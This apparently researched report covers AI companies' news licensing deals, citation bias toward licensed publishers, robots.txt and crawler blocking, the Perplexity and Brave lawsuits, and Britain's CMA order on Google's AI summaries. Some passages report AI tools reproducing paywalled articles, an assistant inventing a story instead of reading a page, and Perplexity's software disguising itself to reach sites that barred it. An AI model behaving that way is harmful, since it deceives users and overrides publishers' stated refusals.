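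ChatGPT cited pages from publishers that had signed only with OpenAI 112% more often than unlicensed pages, while the other assistants cited them 45% more often. The publishers' general popularity can explain the 45%, but probably not the additional advantage on ChatGPT. Google's partners had no such advantage in Google's products, and Perplexity's partners had little or none in Perplexity. BuzzStream found no citations of AP in Gemini, although Google had licensed a live AP feed for it.

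The German study *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, compared the ChatGPT website with the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder, the study drew on more than 24,000 answers to news questions, collected over five weeks. Axel Springer's *Welt* and *Bild* accounted for about 13% of references on the website and 2% through the API. The website also cited public broadcasters more, at 34.6% against 12.2%, so it seems to favor established outlets in general, but the proportional increase was much larger for Axel Springer's titles.

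The think tank Agora asked five assistants for current news and links. *The new gatekeepers*, an account of the study by the public relations agency Fink & Fuchs, says that ChatGPT cited *Welt* more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. The other four assistants each cited a public broadcaster most often. Agora suggested that the Axel Springer deal might partly explain why ChatGPT cited *Welt* so often.

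The evidence from Britain is weaker. The Institute for Public Policy Research's *Revealed* (2026) found that ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, an OpenAI partner, in 58% of its answers to 100 news queries. But Gemini used the *Guardian* in 53%, so the newspaper's contract with OpenAI may explain very little of its prominence in ChatGPT.

A deal with OpenAI therefore probably makes a publisher more visible in ChatGPT. The evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not explained how it chooses sources and nobody seems to have compared a publisher's citations before and after it signed. The advantage may not last. OtterlyAI and PressRanger note that ChatGPT's citation behavior changed on August 8, 2026, after they had collected their main data.

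The additional citations also may not go to news. Among the licensed publishers' citations, 58.8% went to lists of the best products, buying and money guides, and product reviews, while 5.1% went to dated news articles. A contract might bring more citations to the Courier's guide to local plumbers than to its footbridge investigation.

### The arguments for and against signing

The best argument for a deal is that it brings in money now, while a publisher that goes to court may wait years and lose. Thomson Reuters, the owner of the Reuters news agency, reported $33 million in AI licensing revenue, according to Price. A contract is also binding, unlike robots.txt, which is a request. If OpenAI displayed more of an article than a contract allowed, the publisher could sue for breach without arguing about fair use. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that licensing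 lets publishers keep measurable control over their work while developers get reliable material lawfully.

A publisher's rights under a licensing deal are useful only if it can tell when the developer breaks the terms. Brookings says publishers negotiate "blind" because they don't know how often developers use their articles or what that use earns. A contract could require regular usage reports and an independent audit, but outsiders cannot see whether any contract does. Both sides have a commercial reason for secrecy, since neither wants its next negotiating partner to know the price. But secrecy mostly helps the developer, which knows the terms it has agreed with every publisher, while each publisher knows only its own.

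Supporters also expect deals to bring readers through attribution and links. Price reports TollBit data showing that the click-through rate from AI products fell from 8.8% to 1.3% during 2025 for publishers with direct deals. For publishers without deals, TollBit (2026) recorded a fall from 0.8% to 0.27%. Publishers with deals still had nearly five times the rate of others, so Brookings slightly overstates the decline when it concludes that the advantage of having a deal "had essentially evaporated". But a click-through rate of 1.3% will not replace the readers who once came from search.

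Deals can also make publishers more dependent on AI developers. AI answers reduce publishers' traffic, so publishers need licensing income, which comes from the same developers. Brookings calls this a "double bind" and notes that Google and Microsoft both build AI products and control parts of the licensing market. A publisher may hesitate to refuse a poor renewal offer, and its reporters also have to cover the company that pays it. Non-exclusive contracts reduce the risk, since a publisher with four customers can withstand losing one, but few publishers have that many.

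For readers, the more serious concern is that money may influence which news they see. IPPR worries that assistants will favor licensed outlets and leave out others without telling users why. Developers may have a legitimate reason to cite partners more, since contracts can give them fuller and fresher text, but users cannot tell this apart from paid placement. Competition between assistants may not solve the problem. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found that neither the quality nor the political leaning of cited news sources significantly affected which answers users preferred. IPPR has proposed standard labels showing where an answer comes from.

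Licensing is not the only reason AI assistants cite a narrow range of news outlets. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared how AI citations and web traffic are distributed among outlets. Depending on the AI system, citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic. The systems included Google's AI Overviews, where OtterlyAI and PressRanger found no advantage for Google's partners. Ending the deals would therefore not make assistants cite a wide range of newspapers.

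Small publishers have the strongest complaint about licensing. Local, minority-language and specialist outlets are largely missing from the market, and five media groups receive 69% of all citations to licensed publishers. Developers have little reason to negotiate with thousands of small newspapers, particularly when they can use the articles without a deal. Marketplaces could reduce the cost of making a deal by offering standard terms, but those that admit publishers only by invitation don't help the small publishers they leave out. Brookings warns that large technology companies could buy the start-ups that run independent marketplaces.

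IPPR wants collective licensing, in which many publishers negotiate together. Brookings would go further and have the law set license rates, while letting publishers opt out and make their own deals. Either system could pay newspapers that no developer would approach individually. But statutory rates might be lower than what News Corp can get alone, so the most influential publishers have less reason than others to support them. If the largest publishers opted out, the collective license would mainly cover the newspapers that developers are least willing to pay for.

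## Blocking AI crawlers, and the dispute with Perplexity

A publisher will struggle to sell its articles to an AI developer that can take them for free. Since August 2023, many news sites have disallowed AI crawlers in their robots.txt files, and some have paid network companies to block them. AI companies have still obtained articles through software that ignores robots.txt, crawlers that hide their identity, and firms that resell copies. Publishers have sued the AI search company Perplexity over its copying, and in 2026 they also sued the browser company Brave.

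### How OpenAI came to offer an opt-out

In May 2023, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a feature that could open web pages. Users soon discovered that ChatGPT would sometimes print a paywalled article if they gave it the address and asked for the text. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content*, the head of Microsoft's Bing promised to alert OpenAI. Bing's own chatbot already left such text out of its answers if the publisher had flagged the page as paywalled.

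OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's browsing feature on July 3. In a notice quoted in CMSWire's *OpenAI enables ChatGPT Bing web browser plugin after 3 dark months*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT might "inadvertently fulfill" a request for a page's full text and that the company wanted to "do right by content owners". The Decoder's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT browsing with clumsy justification* pointed out that many online tools already bypassed paywalls. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, since it announced its first news licensing deal, with the Associated Press, the same month.

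In early August, OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, and the robots.txt lines that websites could use to block it. The company said that pages the crawler collected could make future models more accurate, and that it filtered out paywalled sources. It did not present the opt-out as a response to complaints. Calvano (2025) found in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that the number of websites with rules for GPTBot rose from zero to almost 125,000 that month and reached 578,000 by November.

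Browsing returned in late September. OpenAI said the feature now followed robots.txt and identified itself to websites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols*. The Decoder's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT loose on the internet again* found that ChatGPT could no longer read the latest news from the *New York Times*.

OpenAI still lets sites opt out of training, but it no longer promises that ChatGPT-User, the software that opens pages for users, will comply with robots.txt. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that OpenAI removed that statement on December 9, 2025. OpenAI's reason is that a person has asked for the page.

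### What robots.txt cannot do

Suppose the Eastmere Courier wants to appear in ChatGPT's search answers, but not in its training data, and wants to keep ChatGPT away from its investigations when a user asks about them. It could publish these rules:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /investigations/
```

OpenAI says it follows the first two rules. It may ignore the third, which covers the reporting the Courier most wants to protect. The second rule also weakens the third, because OpenAI's search crawler may index the investigations anyway. To prevent that, the Courier would have to bar the search crawler from the same folder, which would remove those articles from ChatGPT's search answers.

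The file also covers only one host. Specification.website's *robots for AI crawlers* explains that a subdomain needs its own file, so these rules would not protect an archive on a different host.

AI developers disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to pages a user has requested. Perplexity takes the same position as OpenAI, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. The argument for an exemption is that nobody expects a web browser to check robots.txt, even one that blocks ads. But a person using a browser still visits the Courier's site, where the newspaper can offer a subscription, while a person using an assistant may not visit the site. The assistant also chooses which pages to open, so the user may never have asked for the Courier.

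### How many sites block, and how often bots disobey

News sites block AI crawlers much more often than other sites do, but the rate depends on which sites and bots a study counts. The figures below come from Zhao and Berman, Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026), and TollBit's data in PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*.

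| Sites | What they refuse | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 large news sites | An OpenAI crawler, at some point | About 75% |
| 500 leading news sites | AI crawlers | Under 60% |
| Leading retailers | AI crawlers | Under 10% |
| Sites on Cloudflare's network, September 2026 | AI training | 17% |
| North American sites, first half of 2026 | Perplexity's page fetcher | 26% |
| European sites, first half of 2026 | Perplexity's page fetcher | 13% |

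TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.3% of AI bot visits in the second quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt. By the fourth quarter, the figure was 30% for all AI scrapes and 42% for those by ChatGPT-User, Digiday reported. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that European sites had disallowed. The 2026 figure covers different bots and sites, so it does not show that compliance improved.

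TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator never promised to obey robots.txt. A bot that few sites name in robots.txt has few rules to break, so a low count may only mean that the bot is obscure. TollBit earns money by helping publishers charge bots, so it has an interest in showing that robots.txt fails. Some of its findings may also reflect its customers. It reported that European sites suffered much more AI scraping than North American ones, but Cloudflare and DataDome did not see the same gap in their own data, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. TollBit may also undercount, because it can only count bots it identifies and may miss crawlers posing as human visitors.

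### Whether blocking costs a news site readers

Zhao and Berman's finding that large publishers lost about 7% of their weekly visits after blocking AI crawlers has become a common argument against blocking. They used difference-in-differences. For example, a hypothetical newspaper, the Courier, blocks AI crawlers in September, and its weekly visits fall from 100,000 to 90,000 by mid-October, while visits to newspapers that have not blocked fall by 3%. Without the block, the Courier would have had about 97,000 visits, so the estimated loss from the block is roughly 7%. This estimate is valid only if the Courier's traffic would otherwise have moved in line with the others'.

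The main sample had 30 large news sites, of which 24 blocked AI crawlers at different times. Before they blocked, their traffic had moved much like the other sites'. Zhao and Berman also assigned random blocking dates and found no comparable effect. Around the time they blocked, 19 of the 24 sites changed nothing else in robots.txt. These checks make it less likely that the drop was a coincidence.

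The headline estimate of a 7% loss is very uncertain. The confidence interval ran from about 1% to 13% in the SimilarWeb traffic data, and the intervals in the other two datasets included zero. A second statistical method estimated a loss of only about 2% in the panel of human web users. The drop was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and sites ranked 101st to 500th showed no drop. The study therefore gives a local newspaper like the Courier little reason to fear a 7% loss.

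The timing also fits poorly with Zhao and Berman's preferred explanation, that readers forget a newspaper when AI assistants stop naming it. Many of the sites blocked crawlers in the second half of 2023. ChatGPT's built-in knowledge then ended in September 2021, and only paying users had browsing, so a new block could hardly have changed what most people saw within six weeks. The blocking sites may have lost readers for some other reason. The sample mixes general newspapers with sites such as ESPN, whose traffic depends on the sports calendar, and the comparison group has only six sites that never blocked crawlers. A study using data from 2026 might also find a larger effect, since far more people now get news from assistants.

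### Blocks and tolls on the network

Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of the web. Because requests pass through its servers before they reach a customer's site, it can refuse a bot that would have ignored robots.txt. On July 1, 2025, it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, while existing customers could block them with one click, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* (2025). Cloudflare said in *Content Independence Day* (2025) that it wanted AI developers to pay for what they crawled.

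Cloudflare also began testing a charge for each visit, called Pay Per Crawl. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025), a site sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay. When one of them requests a page, Cloudflare returns a "payment required" error code and the price. If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price, Cloudflare delivers the page and records the charge.

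This gives a small newspaper a way to charge without negotiating a contract, but it can't make anyone buy. In July 2026, Cloudflare switched to payment per use, with the AI search firms Ceramic.ai and You.com as its first partners, The Next Web (2026) reported. Neither firm runs a major AI assistant. Ceramic.ai will pay when a publisher's content appears in its search results, and You.com's software can buy a single premium article on demand, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

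The same month, Cloudflare tried to pressure much larger companies. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced separate controls for search, training and agents (including fetchers such as ChatGPT-User). From September 15, new customers would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare also planned to treat crawlers that combine search with training as training crawlers. This would have shut Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's search crawlers out of every site that had chosen to block training, unless the site's owner asked for an exception.

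Cloudflare dropped that part of the plan. On September 15, it announced a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse AI training and still appear in search results (Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026)). Cloudflare now turns a customer's refusal into a robots.txt rule for those companies' crawlers. Google and Apple already honored training opt-outs, but Bing did not yet support them (Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026)). Microsoft plans to add support in early 2027.

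The threat may have helped win Microsoft's promise, but the only evidence is the timing. Carrying it out would also have been risky for Cloudflare, because its customers would have disappeared from search results. The compromise avoids that risk, but it relies on a request instead of a block.

### Standards for licensing and access

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, is meant to make such requests more precise. Its early supporters included Reddit, Yahoo and People Inc. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable file of licensing terms. The Courier could allow free use with credit, or ask for a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time its work is used to answer a question. An associated organization offers collective licensing.

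RSL makes it easier to find out what a publisher wants. It does not stop a crawler that ignores the terms, and no large AI developer had committed to it at launch. The terms could still be useful in court, since a developer that takes an article with a stated price can't easily claim it didn't know the publisher wanted payment.

The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, Sky News and the *Telegraph* launched a coalition called SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) in early 2026. It wants common technical standards and licensing terms, so that developers can get journalism lawfully and publishers can see how it is used. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that SPUR's founder, David Buttle, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough readers that they keep their content in its AI products without asking for other compensation.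 If he is right, Google, the biggest buyer, has little reason to adopt a standard that would require it to pay.

### The first accusations against Perplexity

In June 2024, *Forbes* accused Perplexity of copying its paywalled investigation into former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's secretive drone project. Perplexity's Pages feature had produced a version with wording close to the original and only small icons as credit. Perplexity sent that version to users in a notification and made an AI-generated podcast from it.

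Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said the feature had "rough edges". He told the Associated Press that *Forbes* had been right to want the source shown more prominently, and that Perplexity had changed the display in response. His account is strong evidence that *Forbes* caused the change. The change was small, however, because a clearer link gives *Forbes* more credit but does not stop Perplexity from retelling the magazine's investigation.

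Later that month, *Wired* accused Perplexity of obtaining articles from sites that had barred its crawler. Condé Nast, which owns *Wired*, had barred the crawler in robots.txt. *Wired* found that a machine at an IP address Perplexity had not disclosed had visited Condé Nast's sites at least 822 times in three months. To link the address to Perplexity, reporters asked its assistant about pages on websites they controlled and saw visits from the same address. In another test, the assistant didn't open the page it was asked about and invented a story about a girl in a magical forest.

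Srinivas first said that *Wired* misunderstood how Perplexity and the internet worked. He later said that the company also relied on outside crawlers, and that the one *Wired* had identified belonged to a supplier. This may be true, but a robots.txt rule against Perplexity does little for a publisher if Perplexity can buy the page from someone else.

At the end of July 2024, Perplexity announced a program to share advertising revenue with publishers, including *Time*, *Der Spiegel*, *Fortune* and the *Texas Tribune*. The announcement came seven weeks after the *Forbes* complaint, but Semafor had reported in June that Perplexity was already planning such deals. The accusations may have hurried the announcement or improved the terms. In August 2025, Perplexity added a subscription called Comet Plus, set aside $42.5 million for publishers and promised them 80% of the subscription's revenue.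 Both programs count as payment only by the test used for the other cases.

### Cloudflare's test for disguised crawling

In August 2025, Cloudflare published stronger evidence than *Wired*'s. It registered new web domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When asked about the sites, Perplexity still described their contents. Cloudflare reported that after a block, Perplexity used software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and switched between network addresses. It estimated that this software made 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawlers.

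Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped. This showed that a useful assistant could respect a site's refusal to be crawled. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

Perplexity answered that its software was acting for users and was not a crawler. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it millions of requests from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud, and that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. Outsiders can't check the numbers, and Cloudflare had something to gain from the accusation because it sells protection against bots. But even if Perplexity was right about the volume, that would not explain how it described pages on sites that had barred it. Software acting for a user can also identify itself when it opens a page, so it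 doesn't need a disguise.

### The lawsuits

News organizations have since taken Perplexity to court in New York and Tokyo.

| Plaintiff | Filed | Main complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dow Jones and the *New York Post* | October 2024, New York | Perplexity copies their articles to replace them, and attributes invented text to them |
| *Yomiuri Shimbun* | August 2025, Tokyo | Perplexity took 119,467 articles in about five months; the newspaper wants some ¥2.2 billion |
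| *Nikkei* and *Asahi Shimbun* | August 2025, Tokyo | Perplexity stored their articles despite robots.txt; each wants ¥2.2 billion |
| *New York Times* | December 2025, New York | Perplexity kept copying articles after the newspaper had told it to stop |
| CNN | 2026, New York | Perplexity used stories, videos and images without permission |

Perplexity named CNN among its first Comet Plus partners less than a year before CNN's suit appeared in Tobitt's list of cases, so sharing revenue with a publisher does not reliably prevent a lawsuit.

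These suits are mostly about grounding, and Perplexity's main defense is that nobody owns facts. When Dow Jones sued, Perplexity said media companies wanted a world in which people had to pay a toll to use publicly reported facts. Judge Stein accepted a similar argument about summaries in the OpenAI case, but that argument does not cover reproducing long passages in a newspaper's own words or attributing invented text to the newspaper.

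Perplexity has also asked the court to narrow CNN's suit, arguing that it isn't liable for automated answers to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. American courts sometimes hold that the user who requests a copy is the one who makes it, as when a customer tells a cable company's remote recorder to save a program. But that customer chooses the program, whereas Perplexity itself picks the articles it uses to answer a question. The argument also does not obviously cover any copies that Perplexity makes before a user asks anything.

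No court seems to have decided whether Perplexity's use of news is fair. In August 2025, a New York judge refused to dismiss the Dow Jones case or move it to California, but did not rule on the central copyright questions. The most useful ruling for publishers so far came in a suit by the discussion site Reddit, which says that Perplexity obtained Reddit posts through SerpApi and other firms that scrape Google's search results. In the summer of 2026, a Manhattan judge let most of the case go ahead, as Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reported. The judge found it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to bypass access controls, according to Tobitt.

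Reddit still has to prove this. If it succeeds, a website could win a case over how a company obtained its pages, even if a court later finds the use fair. However, the law protects technical barriers, not requests. In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally circumvented robots.txt, and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A publisher that wants to use this law therefore needs a login or a block on the server.

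### The suits against Brave

Besides its browser, Brave runs a search engine and sells access to its results to other companies, including AI developers. News Corp is suing Brave for scraping articles and selling them to AI companies. A group of American newspapers, including the *New York Times*, had filed its own suit by early November 2026.

An assistant that buys search results from Brave doesn't need to visit the Courier's website, so the Courier's rules against that assistant's crawler have no effect. The Courier can't easily block Brave either, because doing so through robots.txt would mean blocking Google's crawler too. Brave has said that its crawler doesn't use a distinct name, because many sites allow only Google's, and that it skips pages closed to Google's crawler.

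Brave sued first, in March 2025, after News Corp sent it a legal demand. It asked a court to declare its indexing lawful, arguing that search engines have always copied pages and that News Corp's demands would harm a small competitor of Google. The argument is a serious one for indexing, since a new search engine could hardly negotiate with every site on the web, but it is less persuasive for reselling excerpts to AI developers, who may never send the newspaper a reader.

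### Whether blocking changed the products

Blocking has changed what some assistants can read, but has seldom changed how developers design them. OpenAI's training opt-out is the most durable new control. The only evidence that pressure from publishers produced it is the timing, and OpenAI later withdrew the corresponding promise for pages that users request. Perplexity improved how it displays sources because *Forbes* complained publicly, not because anyone blocked it. When sites blocked Perplexity, the company seems to have looked for another way to access them.

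Blocking has done more to give publishers something to sell. Zhao and Berman suggest that some may accept a short-term loss of traffic to strengthen their position in licensing negotiations. Refusing access also gives publishers evidence for a lawsuit, as it did for the Japanese newspapers. But the tolls have attracted few important buyers, and the large sums still go to publishers that can negotiate a contract or afford to sue. For a small newspaper, a server block is useful mainly against bots that identify themselves. It will earn money only if developers need that newspaper's reporting and cannot get it from a reseller.

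## Google's AI summaries and the complaints to competition regulators

Until 2026, a newspaper that blocked Google's main crawler risked its place in Google Search, which few newspapers could do without, whereas one that blocks OpenAI's crawlers risks its place in ChatGPT. Publishers therefore took their complaints about Google's AI summaries to competition regulators. On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let websites keep their content out of the summaries while staying in search. Google released the new control worldwide that August, and in December it began to show publishers how many clicks they get from the summaries. Few publishers seem to have opted out so far, because a newspaper that withdraws alone does not get back the readers it has lost.

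### Why publishers could not refuse

Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 and estimates that they now have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*. Googlebot collects pages for both the summaries and the ordinary search results, so most publishers were unwilling to block it and risk their place in those results.

Publishers could not keep their work out of Google's AI summaries by blocking Google-Extended in robots.txt. Google-Extended covers Gemini and other products outside Search, while AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Search. The Courier could have blocked it and still found its inspection report summarized at the top of a results page. Columbia Journalism Review reported that testimony in the US antitrust case against Google had confirmed that the block did not apply to AI features in Search.

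The only other option was to limit the excerpts Google could show. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* says that its older controls over featured snippets, the extracts above some results, also apply to AI Overviews. A publisher that used them also removed text from its ordinary listing that might persuade someone to click.

After finding that Google had illegally monopolized search, US judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. He declined to give publishers a way to opt out of Google's AI products because he had not heard "testimony from a single publisher" (Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*). He accepted that generative AI had created problems for publishers, but wrote that there could be "no cure without evidence to support it".

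### What the summaries do to traffic

Some evidence was already public by then. The Pew Research Center, an American research organization, found that people who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, half the rate of people who did not see one (Fortune, 2025). They clicked on a link inside the summary 1% of the time, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Columbia Journalism Review also cited figures from the web analytics company Similarweb showing that the share of Google news searches that ended without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched.

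Google rejected such studies. Its August 2025 statement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*, attributed their findings to "flawed methodologies, isolated examples", and traffic changes that predated its AI features. Google said the number of clicks it sent to websites was "relatively stable", but it gave no figures. It also said people were searching more than ever, and Pixel Envy noted that a stable number of clicks would then mean fewer clicks per search. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has argued that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", visits by people who leave a page almost immediately.

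The objection to the methods has some merit. Pew compared searches that produced a summary with searches that did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, someone who asks when a library closes may not need to open a web page, whether or not Google writes a summary. Similarweb's before-and-after comparison could also reflect other changes in search or the news.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoided this problem with an experiment. According to PPC Land, it involved 1,065 desktop users of Chrome. Each installed a browser extension, which for a randomly chosen group removed AI Overviews from the results page as it loaded. The researchers observed everyone for two weeks in early 2026. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements did not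 change.

The experiment also tested Reid's argument. If AI Overviews removed mainly bounce clicks, the visits that remained should have been longer. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how quickly people left a website or how long they stayed. People who saw the summaries also did not rate their searches as better or find information more easily. The loss of clicks was concentrated in searches where the summary appeared at the top of the page.

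The 39.8% drop applies only to searches where Google shows a summary, so websites lost a smaller share of their total Google traffic. Suppose 10,000 people a month used to reach the Courier through Google, and summaries now appear on 40% of those searches. The Courier would lose 39.8% of 4,000 clicks, or about 1,600 readers, which is 16% of the total. The study is a preliminary draft that left out phones and measured clicks to all outside websites, not just news sites. Still, it is much better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier comparisons.

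The loss may also vary over time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reports data from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, which had tracked falling click rates for 18 months. On searches with an AI Overview, the click rate for ordinary results rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, still below the 3.2% of January 2025.

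### How the British case reached an order

A 2024 British statute lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose binding rules on it, called conduct requirements. The CMA does not first have to prove that the company has broken competition law. It designated Google in general search on October 10, 2025.

On January 28, 2026, the CMA proposed a conduct requirement governing Google's use of publishers' content. The CMA was concerned that publishers had too little choice over how Google's AI used their pages, that they could not see how it used them, and that Google did not credit them effectively. Google wrote that it was "exploring" an opt-out for its AI search features. According to PPC Land, Google called this a huge engineering challenge because the new control must not affect ordinary indexing and ranking.

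Google went further on March 18, when it said it was developing the opt-out. Publishers had asked for more. DMG Media, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, argued that Google should have to exclude publishers unless they opted in, according to VideoWeek (2026). The trade group News Media Europe worried that Google could get withheld articles from other companies, which would make publishers' choice "illusory".

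The announcement also weakened Google's case against regulation. The CMA reasoned in its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), that if Google was already building a control, requiring it to provide one was unlikely to be very burdensome.

### What the order requires

The rules in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI answers that Google shows to people in Britain. The CMA gave foreign publishers the same options as British ones so that a British newspaper that opted out would not lose readers to a foreign one that couldn't opt out.

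**Control.** Google must let publishers withhold their pages from both training and grounding, in its AI search features and in products outside Search such as the Gemini assistant. For grounding in AI search features, publishers must be able to choose which directories and individual pages to withhold. The Courier could withhold its whole investigations folder or just the footbridge report. Google must not get around a refusal by obtaining the pages elsewhere, for instance by paying another company to crawl the site.

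**Transparency.** Google must explain how it uses publishers' pages for training and grounding, and what each control does. It must also give publishers detailed figures on how people respond to their content in the summaries. The CMA's notes on interpreting the order list these figures as link appearances, clicks, and the click-through rate (clicks divided by appearances). The CMA also expects Google to label visits that come from an AI feature. The Courier could then use its own systems to check whether those visitors read to the end or subscribed, without relying on Google's view of their quality.

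The order's attribution rule requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to credit sources clearly and accurately and to give users a way to reach them. This is the weakest part of the order, because Google must also take account of the user's experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources. The CMA considered making Google publish figures on how often its summaries are factually correct, but decided to require only an explanation of how Google measures accuracy. It thought publishing the figures could put Google at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't have to publish theirs, and it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than they were.

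Google must not penalize a publisher for opting out, for example by ranking its pages lower in ordinary search results. The CMA added this rule after the consultation because publishers might fear that opting out in Britain would lead Google to demote them elsewhere.

### Which of the publishers' requests succeeded

The CMA's decision records who asked for what, so publishers' influence on the British order is unusually easy to trace.

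| Request | Decision | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Include fine-tuning in the control | Accepted | Google could otherwise fine-tune on pages withheld from grounding |
| Let publishers withhold single pages | Accepted | Many sites mix pages they can afford to withdraw with pages they cannot |
| Separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Refused | More onerous, and too complicated for publishers |
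| Separate crawlers for search and AI | Refused | Similar benefits at a higher cost |
| Stop Google from using withheld pages found in open-source datasets | Refused | Anyone may use such datasets |
| A complaints procedure for wrong attribution | Refused | Too onerous, given the billions of websites in Google's index |
| Fair payment terms | Postponed | The CMA will first watch how the order affects bargaining |

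The original proposal did not cover fine-tuning of the models behind the AI search features. Publishers argued that if the Courier withheld its archive from grounding, Google could instead fine-tune a model on the archive and get some of the same value. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic, and that some of these models also helped rank ordinary results, so excluding a site might lead Google to misjudge the site's relevance.

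In later talks, Google conceded that it could keep pages withheld through Google-Extended out of fine-tuning for the models used only to write AI search answers. It did not expect to need another control to do this. It could not remove pages already in those models, and the order does not require it to. The Courier therefore seems to need Google-Extended to stay out of training and the new control to stay out of grounding.

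Publishers wanted separate controls because the AI features differ. A newspaper might accept a short AI Overview with links above the ordinary results but refuse AI Mode, where a conversation can replace the results page. Publishers also feared that Google would use the more valuable feature to secure their content for the other. Google said the two were becoming a single experience, since users can move between them mid-search. The CMA accepted that separate controls could work, but it had not seen evidence that publishers needed them to make a meaningful choice. This is one of its less convincing conclusions, because publishers already manage longer lists of crawlers and a few more settings would be unlikely to confuse them.

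The dispute over crawlers was about trust as well as cost. If Google used one crawler for search and another for AI, the Courier could block the second on its own server and see in its logs what each had copied, instead of relying on a setting inside Google. The BBC, the *Guardian*'s owner and several trade associations preferred separate crawlers. The CMA answered that publishers would still have to trust Google, because it could pass pages from its search crawler to its AI systems internally, and that the regulator would therefore have to monitor Google either way.

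The CMA noted that Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025. A second crawler on that scale would burden websites as well as Google, even if the cost to each site was small. Some publishers doubted Google's cost estimates because it already runs several crawlers, but the CMA replied that those are much smaller. The CMA's reasoning on monitoring is sound, but publishers did lose a way to check on Google themselves, because they can observe a crawler, while only the CMA can demand to see what happens inside Google.

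The exception for open-source datasets leaves a larger gap, because it would presumably let Google train on old copies of the Courier's articles in Common Crawl's archive, no matter which controls the newspaper used.

### What Google delivered

On the day of the order, Google began testing a switch in Search Console, its free tool for website owners. If a site uses the switch, Google does not show it in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI summaries in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles, or use its content to ground their answers. Google made the switch available worldwide on August 31, as Abu-Fadel reported, three months before the British deadline.

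Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) described reports that showed how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, broken down by page, country, device and date, but did not include clicks. An unnamed search specialist at a lifestyle publisher told Digiday that Google was probably withholding click data because it would show how few readers the summaries sent to websites.

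The CMA had given Google until December 3 to provide click data. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, reported on December 1 that Google was starting to show clicks and click-through rates to sites everywhere, not only in Britain. Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) also reported that Google had extended the data worldwide before the British deadline. It is unclear whether Google also released the labels for visits from AI features. Controls for single pages are due by March 3, 2027.

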